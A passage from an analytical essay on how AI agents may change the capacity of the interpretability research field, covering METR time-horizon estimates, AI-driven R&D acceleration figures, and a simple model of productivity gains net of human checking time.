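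Time horizons are also much shorter on real work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam also found that the gap was growing.

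Judgement appears to account for much of the difference. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing a good evaluation is a lot like choosing a good interpretability project. In the MATS study's terms, current agents look more like iterators than connectors, so they may ease the shortage of iterators without doing much about the shortage of connectors.

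*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR saw no sign yet of bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration.

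The estimate covers AI development at Anthropic, so the figure for interpretability could be higher or lower. In July 2025 Nanda thought that coding assistants might be helping interpretability more than the development of new models, because they were better at writing small new programs than at working in large existing ones. His latest group of MATS fellows had been noticeably more productive than earlier groups. He guessed that language models were the reason, but said the fellows might just be very good. This is one mentor's impression of about eight people, but it predates the current generation of agents by more than a year.

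### Headcount when agents do part of the work

How much agents add to a team depends on how much of the work they can take over and how long people spend checking it. Suppose agents take over a share *f* of the hours in a typical project, and people then spend an extra *c*, as a share of the original hours, on checking. Each researcher can complete

s = 1 / (1 − f + c)

times as many projects as before. If agents take over 60% of the work and checking takes 10%, each researcher completes twice as many. If checking takes 40%, the gain is only 25%, and if it takes 60%, there is no gain at all. The agents in *SAEScientist-Bench* often misread their own measurements, so for interpretability the checking time could matter more than the share of work that agents take over.

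A field of 120 people who each work twice as fast can complete as many projects as 240 people did before. Hiring the extra 120 would take 3.6 years at 21% annual growth. With the 25% gain, the same 120 people would do the work of 150, equivalent to a little over a year of hiring. Some of the extra projects would be less useful, since agents built on the same model may have similar ideas and duplicate each other's work more than people would.

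The gain will also differ between teams. Some university groups have little money for agents, while a large AI company can give its interpretability researchers early access to its best models and run thousands of experiments at once. A researcher in either place still counts as one FTE. Headcount has always been an imperfect measure of capacity because researchers differ in skill and equipment, but those differences used to change slowly enough that a growing headcount usually meant growing capacity.

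Anthropic has proposed metrics for the pace of AI development that would capture some of this, including the share of research and development that AI performs and how the company allocates its computing power. A version for interpretability might report how much computing power the team used, how much of the experimental work agents did, and how many hours people spent checking that work. Without such figures, a staff count could be misleading. If agents take over the experiments that junior researchers now run, a laboratory might hire fewer junior researchers, and its interpretability team could shrink while producing more research.
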